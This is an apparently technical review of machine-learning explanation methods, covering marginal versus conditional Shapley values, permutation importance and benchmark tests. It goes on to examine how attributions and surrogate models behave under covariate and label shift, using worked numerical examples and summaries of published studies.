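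Shuffling feature j creates a covariate shift even though nothing in the world has changed. The model was trained on inputs from the joint distribution P(X_j, X_−j), but the shuffled inputs come from P(X_j) P(X_−j). Each feature keeps its own distribution, but feature j no longer depends on the others. If the shuffled data contain combinations with zero probability in the source, training gave the model no information about the right output for them, and accuracy on held-out source data doesn't measure how the model behaves on them.

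### Two models that agree on every real person

Suppose half the people in a data set for choosing life jackets are 190 cm tall, weigh 90 kg and need a large jacket. The other half are 160 cm tall, weigh 55 kg and need a small one. Model A uses only height and model B only weight, and both output 1 for a large jacket and 0 for a small one. Both are right about everyone in the data, so no accuracy test on these data can distinguish them. But for somebody who is 190 cm tall and weighs 55 kg, A outputs 1 and B outputs 0.

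Now take a tall, heavy person and compute Shapley values, with the whole data set as the reference. Let a be the model's output for 190 cm and 55 kg, and b its output for 160 cm and 90 kg. Before we reveal anything, the average output is 0.5. If we reveal the height, the weight still comes from the reference data, so the average is (1 + a)/2. If we reveal the weight instead, it is (1 + b)/2. With both revealed, the output is 1. Averaging over the two orders gives

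φ_height = (1 + a − b)/4 and φ_weight = (1 − a + b)/4

For models that fit these data, the attributions therefore depend only on a − b, the difference between the outputs for two people who do not occur in the data. A third model, C, is a flexible regression that also fits the data perfectly, but it outputs 3 for 190 cm and 55 kg, and 0 for 160 cm and 90 kg. Weight then gets an attribution of −0.5, although everyone heavy in the data needs the larger jacket.

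The alternative is to draw the missing features only from people who match the case on the features already revealed:

v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]

Everybody who is 190 cm tall weighs 90 kg, so revealing either feature alone brings the average to 1, and each feature gets 0.25. This holds for every model that fits the data, including model A, which does not use weight.

| Model | a | b | Marginal: height, weight | Conditional: height, weight |
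|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (height only) | 1 | 0 | 0.50, 0 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| B (weight only) | 0 | 1 | 0, 0.50 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| C (flexible) | 3 | 0 | 1.00, −0.50 | 0.25, 0.25 |

The kind of Shapley value that differs between A and B is called marginal, interventional or off-manifold. The kind that is the same for all three models is called conditional, observational or on-manifold. The data manifold is the region of feature space where real cases lie.

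"Interventional" is the most confusing of these names. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) points out that it refers to intervening on the prediction program's inputs, ignoring how the features cause one another in the real world. That paper uses "causal" for values that account for those causes. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) treats the marginal and interventional distributions as separate options, and uses partial knowledge of the causal order to compute the interventional one. Sarpong and Commey recommend that any paper that reports Shapley attributions name the version it computes.

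### The argument for marginal sampling

The original SHAP paper defined its values with the conditional average but approximated it with the marginal average, which is easier to compute. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) conclude that the marginal average should have been the definition, and they warn researchers against trying to improve the software by estimating the conditional average more accurately.

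Their argument separates a person's real features from the numbers that go into the program. Real height and weight have common causes, so when we learn that somebody is tall, we expect a higher weight. But if we overwrite the height in the program's input, the weight in the input stays as it was. The output depends only on the numbers in the program. To measure the effect of some of them, we should therefore set those by hand and let the rest vary as they usually do. In the notation of Judea Pearl, where do(·) marks an intervention, this gives

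E[ f(X) | do(X_S = x_S) ] = E[ f(x_S, X_−S) ]

The right-hand side is the marginal average. It keeps the correlations among the features we have not set, and we can compute it without knowing about causes outside the program. The main example against conditional values has the same structure as model A. Two binary features are always equal and the function returns the first, but conditional values still give the second a nonzero attribution.

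Janzing and colleagues also ran experiments with linear models, taking a feature's coefficient times its distance from the mean as the correct attribution. On smartphone movement data, marginal Shapley values came closer to this attribution than conditional ones did. But the attribution they took as correct is the formula for the marginal Shapley value in a linear model, so the experiment can't show which definition is better. It mainly shows how much the two can differ in practice.

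Chen and colleagues recommend marginal values for explaining a particular model and conditional values for learning about the world. In a more practical test of marginal values, they trained a logistic regression to predict default on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, and ranked each applicant's features by their Shapley values. They then set up to ten features to their averages, one after another, and recorded the change in the predicted log-odds of default. The log-odds fell much further when they followed the marginal ranking, because the conditional ranking placed correlated features high even though they had little effect on the model's output. The test favours marginal values because, like them, it changes one feature while leaving correlated ones alone. This matters little here, since a feature's effect on the log-odds in this model is the same whether or not the input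 is realistic.

Crediting an unused feature can also be useful. In the same paper, a linear model predicts five-year mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, using survey data on 25,535 people. The model does not use body mass index, so that feature's marginal value is zero, but its conditional value is not, because it is correlated with features the model does use. Chen and colleagues suggest that an auditor could use conditional values to find out whether a model depends indirectly on a sensitive feature that its developers removed.

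We can calculate how credit moves between correlated features in another of their examples, f(x) = x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃. Every feature has mean 0 and variance 1, and the case to explain is (1, 1, 1). The marginal values are 1, 2 and 3 whatever the correlations. If x₂ and x₃ are jointly normal with correlation ρ, and x₁ is independent of both, the conditional values are 1, 2 + ρ/2 and 3 − ρ/2. With ρ = 0.9 they are 1, 2.45 and 2.55, so the values for x₂ and x₃ differ by only 0.1, although their coefficients differ by 1.

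### The argument for staying near the data

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) object in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* that marginal values depend on model behaviour that nobody has trained or tested. To show how this can hide discrimination, they trained a neural network to predict from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000. They then trained it further with a penalty for changing its output when only the recorded sex was flipped. The new network agreed with the old one on over 98.5% of the data and was just as accurate, but its average marginal value for sex was zero. The conditional values were similar for both networks. If other features reveal a person's sex, a model can treat men and women differently without using the sex column.

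In a second experiment, where the right answer is known, Frye and colleagues generated 10,000 cases with 20 features each. In 99% of them, all 20 features were noisy readings of the same hidden value, 0 or 1. In the remaining 1%, the outliers, the first five features were readings of the opposite value. An outlier detector learned to separate the two groups perfectly, so a correct explanation of an outlier should give its five largest attributions to the first five features. Marginal values failed this test for a quarter of the outliers with minimal noise and for two-thirds at the highest noise level, while conditional values failed far less often. Marginal values fail because mixing features from cases with different hidden values creates new outliers, which distort the averages.

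Conditional values also describe the world more closely. If the model's output equals the real P(Y|X), the conditional average for a set S equals P(Y|X_S), the probability of the outcome given only those features. Frye and colleagues checked this link on survey data about drug use, where a random forest (an average of many decision trees) predicted LSD use from ten yes-or-no answers about other drugs. They trained a separate forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of answers and measured how much accuracy each answer added on average. The results agreed with the conditional values of the original forest.

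Avoiding such inputs requires estimating the distribution of the missing features for every set of revealed ones. Counting matching rows works for ten yes-or-no features, but not for many features or continuous ones. Frye and colleagues tried two substitutes. One is a generative model that fills in missing features and can be used with any predictor trained on the same data. The other is a network that predicts the original model's output from partial inputs. It needs about a tenth as many evaluations of the original model, but has to be retrained for every model. On the drug data, marginal sampling predicted the model's output from partial inputs with a mean squared error of 0.0634, and the lowest possible error was 0.0436. The generative model reached 0.0536, about halfway to that minimum, and the network reached 0.0441.

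Computing time can matter too. In the gene experiment by Chen and colleagues, preparing the conditional values took six hours on a laptop. They got similar results in seconds by using marginal values and replacing the Lasso with an Elastic Net, a linear model that itself spreads weight over correlated genes.

*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) proposes a compromise that keeps the marginal calculation but uses only completed inputs near the data. In the life jacket example, the only allowed weight for a height of 190 cm is 90 kg, so both features get 0.25, the same as with conditional values.

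The disagreement is about whether a model's behaviour on inputs outside the data matters. For an auditor who wants to know how a model treats the people it has been used on, the census experiment is a strong argument against relying on marginal values, because a zero for sex was no evidence of equal treatment. But models A and B treat tall, light people differently, and this will matter as soon as such a person needs a life jacket. Conditional values computed on the original data don't reveal the difference, because they are the same for both models.

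### Permutation importance and extrapolation

Permutation importance, which relies on shuffling a feature, has the same problem. Hooker and Mentch studied it with simulated data, so that they knew the right ranking. Ten features, each uniform between 0 and 1, produced the outcome

y = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅ + 0·x₆ + 0.5x₇ + 0.8x₈ + 1.2x₉ + 1.5x₁₀ + noise

The first five features should therefore be equally important. Hooker and Mentch fitted random forests, neural networks and linear models to 2,000 observations and averaged the rankings over repeated simulations. When all features were independent, all three kinds of model ranked them in the correct order. When x₁ and x₂ had a correlation parameter of 0.9, the linear models kept the correct order, but the forests and networks ranked x₁ and x₂ above x₃, x₄ and x₅. They often ranked the pair above x₉ too, although x₉ has a larger coefficient.

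The error comes from combining shuffling with a flexible model that has to extrapolate. Shuffling gives the right answer when applied to the true formula. Hooker and Mentch showed this with an even simpler case, y = x₁ + noise, where x₂ is irrelevant but closely correlated with x₁. In the narrow diagonal band where the data lie, a random forest's predictions correctly depend only on x₁. In the empty corners, where one feature is high and the other low, each tree has to use an average from one end of the band or the other. Shuffling x₂ moves many cases into those corners, which changes the predictions and makes x₂ appear important.

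In a variant where x₁ and x₂ should have ranked below x₃, x₄ and x₅, a weak correlation stopped distorting the ranking once the sample was large enough, but with a strong correlation, x₁ and x₂ still ranked too high at 5,000 observations.

Hooker and Mentch recommend several alternatives, including retraining the model without the feature and permuting it conditionally, so that its new values still fit the other features. Burk and colleagues list ways to generate such values, each with a drawback. For example, assuming a normal distribution is fast but works only for continuous features, while a method based on random forests handles a mix of continuous and categorical features but takes longer.

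Both alternatives instead measure what a feature adds once the others are known. Shuffling height raises model A's error rate from 0 to 50%. Conditional permutation leaves it at 0 because only one height fits each weight, and retraining without height leaves it at 0 because the new model can use weight. Both methods therefore give height an importance of zero, even though it is the only feature model A uses. They are reasonable ways to study the data, but they don't show how model A works.

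### Tests of explanations have the same fault

Researchers often compare attribution methods by deletion. They blank out the pixels that a method ranks highest and measure how much the classifier's output changes, assuming that a larger change means a better ranking. But a photograph with blank patches is unlike anything in the training data, so the output may change because the picture is unfamiliar rather than because it has lost important information.

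*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) proposes a test called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". The tester removes the inputs that an explanation method ranks highest, trains a new model on what remains and measures its accuracy. The training is repeated five times for each method and each level of removal. Because the new model was trained on incomplete inputs, the gaps are no longer unfamiliar to it. On artificial data, accuracy began to fall only when the removal reached the informative features, at 75% removal.

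Retraining makes inputs with missing features familiar to the model, but the test then measures a new model instead of the original. A faithful explanation of model A ranks height first. If we remove height and retrain, the new model uses weight and is still always right, so the faithful explanation appears to be wrong. The ROAR benchmark paper acknowledges that when features are completely redundant, accuracy might not fall until all of them are removed. *Looking deeper into interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* (2023), a survey, raises the same objection for correlated features. It also describes ROAD, a later test that uses 99% less computation because it doesn't retrain the model. ROAD's developers found that ROAR can rank attribution methods differently depending on whether the most or the least relevant pixels are removed first. According to *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*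 (2023), both ROAR and ROAD have a persistent bias related to how blurry an attribution is.

*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) calls explanations that ignore the input distribution "socially misaligned", meaning they give people biased and unhelpful information. One response is counterfactual training, which is meant to make the model robust to the altered inputs that explanation methods use.

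### Marking which inputs count

Another response is to state explicitly which inputs an explanation may consider. Amir, Bassan and Katz (2024), in *Hard to Explain*, do this with a context indicator, a classifier π that outputs 1 for inputs that count and 0 for all others. ("Context" here means a set of admissible inputs, not the circumstances in which data arise.) A set of features S is normally a sufficient reason for a prediction if fixing those features guarantees it, whatever values z the others take. With a context indicator, the guarantee has to hold only for admissible inputs:

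for all z: if π(x_S, z_−S) = 1, then f(x_S, z_−S) = f(x)

For model A, height alone is a sufficient reason for the prediction, but weight alone is not. If the indicator π allows only the two kinds of people in the data, weight alone becomes sufficient too. Adding π also changes the advice on how to get a different prediction, from changing height alone to changing height and weight together.

The indicator makes explanations harder to compute. Amir and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, explaining a model with a context indicator is at least as hard as explaining the indicator. Recognizing realistic inputs is often harder than the original prediction task. For example, a simple decision tree may be enough to tell images of the digit 0 from images of the digit 1, but distinguishing images of these digits from all other possible images may take a deep neural network. The table gives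 their results for simple models, alone and with a neural network as the indicator.

| Task | Decision tree | Tree with indicator | Linear classifier | Linear with indicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the fewest features that can change the prediction | Polynomial | NP-complete | Polynomial | NP-complete |
| Find the smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | Σ₂ᴾ-complete | Polynomial | Σ₂ᴾ-complete |
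| Count the completions that change the prediction | Polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete | #P-complete |

"Polynomial" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of features. Nobody knows a polynomial algorithm for any NP-complete problem, and most computer scientists believe none exists. They believe Σ₂ᴾ-complete problems are even harder, and they also consider #P-complete problems, which involve counting, very hard. Even a linear indicator makes the first task NP-complete for a linear classifier.

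These are worst-case results, so they don't rule out fast explanations for a particular model. The indicator may also be wrong about which inputs are realistic. Because it only classifies each input as realistic or unrealistic, the results don't directly cover Shapley values, which depend on how probable each input is.

Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, replace the yes-or-no indicator with a probability distribution D. A set S is now a δ-sufficient reason if, among cases Z from D that match x on S, the model makes the same prediction with probability at least δ:

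Pr_{Z∼D}( f(Z) = f(x) | Z_S = x_S ) ≥ δ

They compare explanations of single predictions with global ones, which average this probability over all cases x from D. The global version is much easier to compute because fixing another feature can never lower the average, though it can lower the probability for a single prediction. In the hiring example, half the applicants are good lifters, all of them men, and the model rejects a man who is not a good lifter. It rejects half of all applicants but only 44% of men, so fixing this man's sex lowers the probability from 0.50 to 0.44. Averaged over all applicants, fixing sex raises it from 0.50 to 0.56.

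This makes a simple algorithm reliable for global explanations. It starts with all the features and repeatedly drops the one whose loss costs least, until dropping any other would bring the probability below δ. The result is minimal in the sense that no smaller set within it would do. How fast this is depends on the distribution:

- If the features are independent, a minimal global sufficient reason for a decision tree takes polynomial time. For a single prediction, no polynomial algorithm exists unless P = NP, meaning unless NP-complete problems have polynomial algorithms after all.
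- If D is an empirical distribution, consisting of the rows of a fixed data set, the global task takes polynomial time for any model that makes its own predictions in polynomial time. For single predictions by neural networks and tree ensembles, it is still intractable unless P = NP.

Finding the smallest possible set is harder. When features are independent and D is empirical, Bassan and colleagues can approximate the smallest global set of features that changes predictions. Their approximation factor grows with the logarithm of the number of rows. For single predictions, they prove that no bounded approximation exists unless P = NP, even if the data set has only one row.

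Both of the easier kinds of distribution have a drawback. If features are assumed to be independent, the method can again test the model on a person who is 190 cm tall and weighs 55 kg. An empirical distribution excludes that person, but it can produce trivial explanations when features take many values. If no two rows have the same income, fixing the income leaves only one matching row, so income alone is a sufficient reason for every prediction, whether or not the model uses it.

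## Do explanations survive a change in the inputs?

An explanation can go wrong even under covariate shift, which looks like the mildest of the three shifts. Suppose the walk-in clinic uses the hospital's model unaltered. At the clinic, 38% of patients have the symptom, compared with 26% at the hospital, but the symptom is an equally strong sign of the disease in both places. Attributions computed on the hospital's records can be wrong for the clinic, because an attribution changes when the comparison group changes. A surrogate model trained to imitate the original on the hospital's records can stop doing so on the clinic's. The original model may also have been trained on few cases like the clinic's, and then even a perfect description of it describes a rule that the data don't support.

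An explanation's faithfulness to a fixed model f depends on how well it matches f on the inputs f receives, not on the outcomes. Only a change in P(X) can therefore affect it. Moving a classifier from one kind of review to another probably changes P(Y|X) as well, but the experiment still shows how faithful an explanation of the classifier is on new inputs.

### Attributions move with their reference

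For a linear model we can calculate the change exactly. Let f(x) = c + Σ a_j x_j, and let m_j be the mean of feature j in the reference data. Revealing feature i replaces its average contribution, a_i m_i, with its actual contribution, a_i x_i. This holds whatever we have revealed before, so for every set S

v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) = a_i (x_i − m_i)

The Shapley value averages these identical terms, which gives the linear formula used earlier, a_i (x_i − m_i). If the features are independent, the marginal and conditional versions agree on this. When the reference moves from source to target, each attribution changes by

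φ_i(target) − φ_i(source) = −a_i × [m_i(target) − m_i(source)]

Suppose a lender's risk score is f = 2x₁ + x₂, where x₁ is the number of missed payments and x₂ is another feature. A borrower with x = (3, 1) applies. The average borrower has missed one payment in ordinary years and four in a recession.

| | Means (1, 0) | Means (4, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Borrower's score | 7 | 7 |
| Average score | 2 | 8 |
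| Attribution of x₁ | 4 | −2 |
| Attribution of x₂ | 1 | 1 |

Missed payments were the main reason the borrower's score was above average, and now they are the reason it is below average, although neither the model nor the borrower has changed. The formula also shows that the attribution of x₁ falls by 6 for every borrower, so the difference between two borrowers on that feature stays the same. The shift therefore doesn't affect an auditor's comparison of borrowers on one feature, but it can change how the features rank for a single borrower.

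A covariate shift can also change only the correlations between features, leaving every mean the same. A linear model's marginal values then stay the same, but its conditional values change because each feature's value includes some of the credit for features correlated with it.

In the symptom example, the attribution for a patient with the symptom was 0.208 at the hospital. At the clinic, where 62% of patients lack the symptom, it is 0.62 × 0.281 = 0.174. The numbers differ because the patient is compared with a different average in each place, 0.100 at the hospital and 0.134 at the clinic. Both are faithful to the model, and both are also true of the world because P(Y|X) is the same in both places. The clinic makes a mistake only if it reports 0.208 and lets readers think the comparison is with its own patients.

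Permutation importance moves in the opposite direction, rising from 0.030 at the hospital to 0.037 at the clinic. For this model it equals 2p(1 − p) × 0.281², where p is the share of people with the symptom. The symptom divides patients more evenly at the clinic, so it explains more of the differences among them, even though it explains less about each patient who has it.

*VARSHAP* (2025) treats the dependence on distant data as a defect. Its case study follows one point while the data change in another region. SHAP gave both features positive attributions before the change, but afterwards the first feature's attribution was larger and the second's was negative. The explanations from LIME and from the paper's own method, which uses local variance, stayed stable. *VARSHAP* argues that an explanation should not change unless the model's behaviour near the case changes. Such an explanation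 suits someone who wants to know what a small change in the inputs would do, but not the borrower above, if she wants to know why her score is better than most other people's this year.

### Surrogates that stop imitating

In the life jacket data, everyone is either tall and heavy or short and light. Model A uses only height. A surrogate that recommends a large jacket to anyone over 70 kg agrees with model A about every person in the data, although it uses the wrong feature. If a fifth of next year's customers are tall and light, the agreement falls to 80%. *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations* (Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani, 2020) gives an example with the same structure, in which two features are perfectly correlated in the source and independent in the target.

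A surrogate can also use the right feature and still fail. Suppose the model is f(x) = x² and the surrogate is the best-fitting straight line. The line has slope 1 if x is uniform between 0 and 1, and slope 2 if x is uniform between 0 and 2. At x = 2, the first line gives 1.83, but the model's output is 4. A simple surrogate can't match a complicated model everywhere, so it fits best where the source had most of its data.

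LIME can introduce a shift in the inputs even before a model is deployed, because it fits its surrogate model to altered copies of the case it is explaining. *A study of data and label shift in the LIME framework* (2019) found that the altered texts could have a considerably different distribution from similar real texts, and that the surrogates' fidelity was not much better than random. *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports that explanations of language models' internal workings lose more faithfulness when the shift is larger.

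How much the explanations change depends on the model. Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026), in *FMMO*, trained tree-based models on American consumer spending data from 2017–2019 and applied them without retraining to data from 2020, the first year of the pandemic. For a random forest, the five features with the highest average SHAP values stayed the same and kept their order. A surrogate, which is a decision tree fitted to imitate the forest, kept four of its top five features when refitted to the 2020 data, but only one kept its rank. For gradient-boosted trees, SHAP and the surrogate each kept four of the top five, and the SHAP ranking changed more. Zafar and colleagues conclude that surrogate trees are more sensitive to shift than SHAP. The spending data support this for only one of the two models, and a refitted tree can change even between two samples from the same year.

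Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, trained a small neural network to predict Californian house prices, using only districts in the middle 80% of incomes. The fidelity of a linear surrogate, measured as the R² between its predictions and the network's (1 is a perfect match), was about 0.65 in the middle range but 0.29 in the poorest tenth. Some of this drop may come from the measure. R² divides the squared gap between the two models by the variance of the network's predictions, so the same gap gives a lower R² if those predictions vary less among poor districts.

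### Faithful descriptions of an unsupported rule

In the richest tenth of districts, the surrogate's fidelity was again about 0.65, so someone who monitored only fidelity would have seen no problem. But the network's typical error was 0.93, up from 0.52 in the middle range. The surrogate's error rose less, from 0.72 to 0.84, so it now predicted prices better than the network did.

The network had seen no incomes that high, so it had to extrapolate. Eshbaugh's figures don't show how much of the extra error this caused, because prices in rich districts may also be harder to predict. A second network trained on those districts would help separate the two causes. Either way, the explanation's fidelity to the network was a poor guide to how well the network described the housing market.

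The life jacket models illustrate such an explanation. An output of 1 means a large jacket and 0 a small one. Model C fits everyone in the data but outputs 3 for a person who is 190 cm tall and weighs 55 kg. With the original data as reference, the average output is 0.5, and the marginal Shapley values of 1.5 for height and 1.0 for weight add up to the difference of 2.5. The explanation is correct that weighing only 55 kg pushed the model's recommendation towards a larger jacket, but nobody in the data supports that rule. For the same customer, the values are 0.5 for height and 0 for weight under model A, and 0 for height and −0.5 for weight under model B, which uses only weight. All three explanations are faithful, but we can't tell from the data which one describes a sensible model.

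### Fraud detection across four periods

*Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (Ozechi, 2026) tested explanations on IEEE-CIS, a public data set of card transactions with 376 features. The earliest 60% of the transactions were the training data, and the rest were split into four consecutive windows of 59,054 transactions each. In every window, more than half the features were distributed significantly differently than in the training period. Two tests detected no significant change in the link between the features and fraud.

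The model is an Isolation Forest, which splits the data at random and gives a high anomaly score to transactions that take few splits to isolate. It never uses the fraud labels. The attribution method ExIFFI follows a transaction through the splits and gives a feature more credit when a split on it leaves few other training cases on the transaction's side. To measure fidelity, Ozechi replaced each transaction's five highest-ranked features with their medians from the training period and recorded the relative change in the anomaly score.

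| Window | Features shifted | Fraud rate | Fidelity, fixed model | Old explanation's effect on a retrained model, relative to a fresh one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.7% | 4.32% | 0.0349 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 70.2% | 3.49% | 0.0337 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 61.4% | 3.13% | 0.0327 | 0.77 |
| 4 | 64.9% | 3.75% | 0.0317 | 0.72 |

For the fixed model, fidelity fell by 9.1% between the first window and the last. The features' order of importance changed little, with rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.83 between neighbouring windows.

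The last column covers models retrained on later data. Replacing the five features ranked highest by the old model's explanation changed the new model's score 72–77% as much as replacing the new model's own top five. This was still about 14 to 16 times the change from replacing five random features.

The 9.1% fall could have occurred without any explanation becoming less accurate. The top five features held only 18% of the total attribution in the first window and 17% in the last, as credit spread over more features. Replacing those five has less effect when their share is smaller, even if they are still the right five. The replacement values come from the training period, so the size of each change also depends on how far current transactions have moved from the old medians. Finally, the comparison starts in a window where 53.7% of the features had already shifted, so it leaves out any earlier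 loss.

The shift may also not have been purely covariate. The fraud rate varied between 3.13% and 4.32%, which Ozechi describes as a moderate label shift, but covariate shift alone can change the outcome rate, as it did at the walk-in clinic. One of the two tests checked whether knowing the fraud label helped a classifier tell new transactions from old ones. About 96% of transactions have the same label, so the label could have helped only a little even if its relationship with the features had changed. This uncertainty affects what the shift should be called, but not the fixed model's fidelity score, which doesn't use the labels.

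The gap between old and fresh explanations was already there in the first window and did not grow, which suggests that it comes mostly from replacing the model and not from the drift. Two forests trained on the same data with different random splits would also give somewhat different explanations, and comparing them would show how different. Ozechi describes the retraining both as using a single window's data and as using all data up to that window, so it is unclear how similar the old and new training sets were. The study is a single-author preprint with one data set, one detector and one attribution method. It supports making new explanations whenever a model is retrained, but it is weak evidence that explanations of an unchanged model decay.

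### Text classifiers outside their domain

Earlier experiments on text found that faithfulness scores can improve on unfamiliar inputs. In *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022) fine-tuned BERT, an early pretrained language model, on one set of reviews and tested it on others. They used two faithfulness scores for explanations that rank words. Comprehensiveness measures how much the probability of the predicted class drops when the top-ranked words are removed. Sufficiency measures how well the model's prediction is preserved when only those words remain. Chrysostomou and Aletras normalized both scores so that higher is better, and expected them to be lower outside the training domain.

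The scores often rose on out-of-domain data. For a model trained on Yelp reviews, the sufficiency of the best attribution method, which multiplies attention weights by their gradients, was 0.32 on other Yelp reviews and 0.45 on sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. But the score for a random ranking of the words also rose, from 0.23 to 0.41, so the best method's score fell from 1.4 times the random score to 1.1 times. Chrysostomou and Aletras call the higher scores misleading and recommend reporting a random baseline beside them. Even relative to this baseline, there was no general decline, since the ratio for the same method rose in about half of the twelve out-of-domain tests and fell in the others.

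Zhao, Chrysostomou and colleagues (2022), in *On the Impact of Temporal Concept Drift on Model Explanations*, repeated the experiment with texts written later than the training data. They tested eight attribution methods on six data sets and divided each faithfulness score by the random baseline. Faithfulness rose or fell depending on the method, and often did not change in step with the model's accuracy. The attention-gradient method was again the most reliable, while LIME and a gradient-based version of SHAP did no better than the random baseline.

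Li, He and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification*, reused the 2022 review data to test a training method meant to make explanations more faithful. When their model moved from the Sentiment Treebank to IMDB film reviews, the sufficiency of the attention-gradient method fell from 0.68 to 0.54, while its comprehensiveness rose from 0.56 to 0.75, so its explanations became less faithful by one score and more faithful by the other. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) discusses such conflicts as a practical problem for developers and auditors. These studies used small models by current standards, but the problem with the scores doesn't depend on model size. Deleting words has different effects on different kinds of text, so a raw score can change even when the explanations are no better or worse.

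### Recomputing on the target

When the reference data don't match the target population, the simplest fix is to recompute the attributions with target data and state which data were used. This requires target inputs but no outcomes. The clinic can use its own patients as the reference instead of the hospital's and report 0.174. An analyst can fix a surrogate similarly, by running the original model on target inputs and fitting the surrogate to its outputs.

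*Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* (2025) automates the first of these repairs with a sliding window, such as the last six months of applications. This keeps the comparison current, but two identical applicants can then get different explanations in different months, so each explanation needs a date. A short window also contains few cases, which brings back the variation between runs that Hwang and colleagues measured. The paper also proposes reweighting SHAP values according to how much each feature has drifted. This is harder to justify, because the drift may be what a reader needs to know about, and the reweighted values no longer generally add up to the difference between the prediction and the average.

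### Importance weighting

Sometimes the analyst has no target records, only a summary such as the share of patients with the symptom. In other cases the explanation needs outcomes, as permutation importance does, and the target's outcomes are not yet known. Importance weighting uses source records instead and gives each one the weight

w(x) = P_T(x) / P_S(x)

For any quantity h that we want to average over the target,

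E_T[h(X)] = Σ_x P_S(x) w(x) h(x) = E_S[w(X) h(X)]

The function h can be the model's prediction, which gives the new reference average, or the squared difference between the model's prediction and a surrogate's. Under covariate shift, h can also depend on Y, because P(Y|X) is the same in both populations.

For the clinic, these weights are the ones already calculated, 1.46 for hospital patients with the symptom and 0.84 for those without it. The weighted average prediction is 0.134, as expected. The clinic can also calculate its permutation importance of 0.037 from the hospital's diagnoses, as long as it draws the shuffled symptoms with the same weights.

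Weighting makes estimates less precise because a few records can count for a lot. A common measure of the loss is the effective sample size:

n_eff = (Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i²

If 260 of 1,000 hospital records have a weight of 1.46 and the other 740 have a weight of 0.84, the effective sample size is about 930, or 93% of the records. If 90% of the clinic's patients had the symptom, the weights would be 3.46 and 0.14, and the effective sample size would be only 320. With many features, the analyst usually has to estimate the weights, which adds error.

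Weighting cannot correct for inputs that appear in the target but not in the source, because there are no source records of them to give more weight to. The effective sample size may not reveal this. Suppose that next year 40% of life jacket customers are tall and heavy, 40% are short and light, and 20% are tall and light. Each of the first two groups makes up half of the old data, so every old record gets a weight of 0.8. Because the weights are equal, the effective sample size is 100%. The surrogate that uses body weight to imitate model A also has a weighted fidelity of 100%, although its real fidelity among the new customers is 80%. The only warning is that the weights average 0.8 instead of 1, and analysts lose that warning if they rescale the weights to average 1.

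### Surrogates built for the worst case

Lakkaraju and colleagues address the case in which nobody knows what the target will be. Their method, ROPE, looks for the surrogate E whose worst disagreement with the original model B is smallest over a set Δ of possible shifts:

Ê = argmin_E max_{δ∈Δ} E_{x∼p}[ ℓ( E(x+δ), B(x+δ) ) ]

Here p is the source distribution of the inputs, ℓ measures disagreement, and δ is a change added to every input. The set Δ contains small changes concentrated on a few features. Because the worst δ for the whole population is hard to find, ROPE minimizes an upper bound in which each case has its own worst δ. If this bound is at most ε, a small change to any single feature changes the outputs of the surrogate and the model by the same amount, to within 2ε on average. A surrogate that uses weight to imitate a model of height would do badly by this standard if Δ allows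 large enough changes.

In the main experiments, Lakkaraju and colleagues built explanations on one group and tested them on another. The data covered about 31,000 defendants on bail in two states, 19,000 students in two school districts and 22,000 patients in two counties. Fidelity was the share of cases in which the explanation and a neural network gave the same answer. It fell between groups by 12–23% for LIME, SHAP and MUSE (a method that produces sets of rules), and by 0–7% for the different versions of ROPE.

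| Explanation of the bail model | Fidelity, first state | Fidelity, second state | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.79 | 0.64 | 19% |
| SHAP | 0.76 | 0.66 | 13% |
| MUSE | 0.75 | 0.59 | 21% |
| ROPE, one logistic regression | 0.61 | 0.59 | 3% |
| ROPE, several rule sets | 0.82 | 0.77 | 6% |

The percentage drop makes the single logistic regression look better than it was. Its fidelity fell little because it was low to begin with, and in the second state it was still lower than that of LIME and SHAP. ROPE with several rule sets, each covering a different group of defendants, is a real improvement because it had the highest fidelity in both states.

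Another experiment tested whether the explanations recovered the model's actual rule. The model was a logistic regression trained on data from the first state, and each method built its explanation from the second state's data. The distance between the model's coefficients and the explanation's was 2.69 for ROPE's single logistic regression, 4.28 for SHAP and 4.37 for LIME. In simulations that changed the correlations between features, ROPE lost less than 10% of its fidelity, and the other methods lost substantially more.

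ROPE protects only against shifts like those in Δ, which the analyst has to choose in advance. It also treats the original model's answers as correct. If Δ includes changes large enough to produce tall, light customers, the surrogate will describe what the model recommends for them, even if the model is C and recommends larger jackets to lighter people. To find out whether those recommendations are right, somebody has to fit jackets on tall, light people and record the sizes.

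## Do explanations survive a change in how common each outcome is?

When the epidemic raises prevalence from 10% to 30%, a model trained earlier still gives patients with the symptom a 0.308 probability of disease, although the correct probability is now 0.632. Label shift therefore makes a model's probabilities wrong even if they were exactly right on the source data. Some explanations of the model still describe the world correctly, provided they use log-odds and keep their old reference data.

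### The same constant for every patient

Let p be the base rate in the source and q the base rate in the target. Taking logarithms of Bayes' rule in its odds form turns the product into a sum:

log[ P(Y=1|x) / P(Y=0|x) ] = log[ P(x|Y=1) / P(x|Y=0) ] + log[ P(Y=1) / P(Y=0) ]

Statisticians call the first term on the right the weight of evidence. It depends only on P(X|Y), so under label shift it is the same in both populations. If ℓ(x) stands for the left-hand side, subtracting the source equation from the target equation leaves

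ℓ_T(x) − ℓ_S(x) = log[q/(1−q)] − log[p/(1−p)] = c

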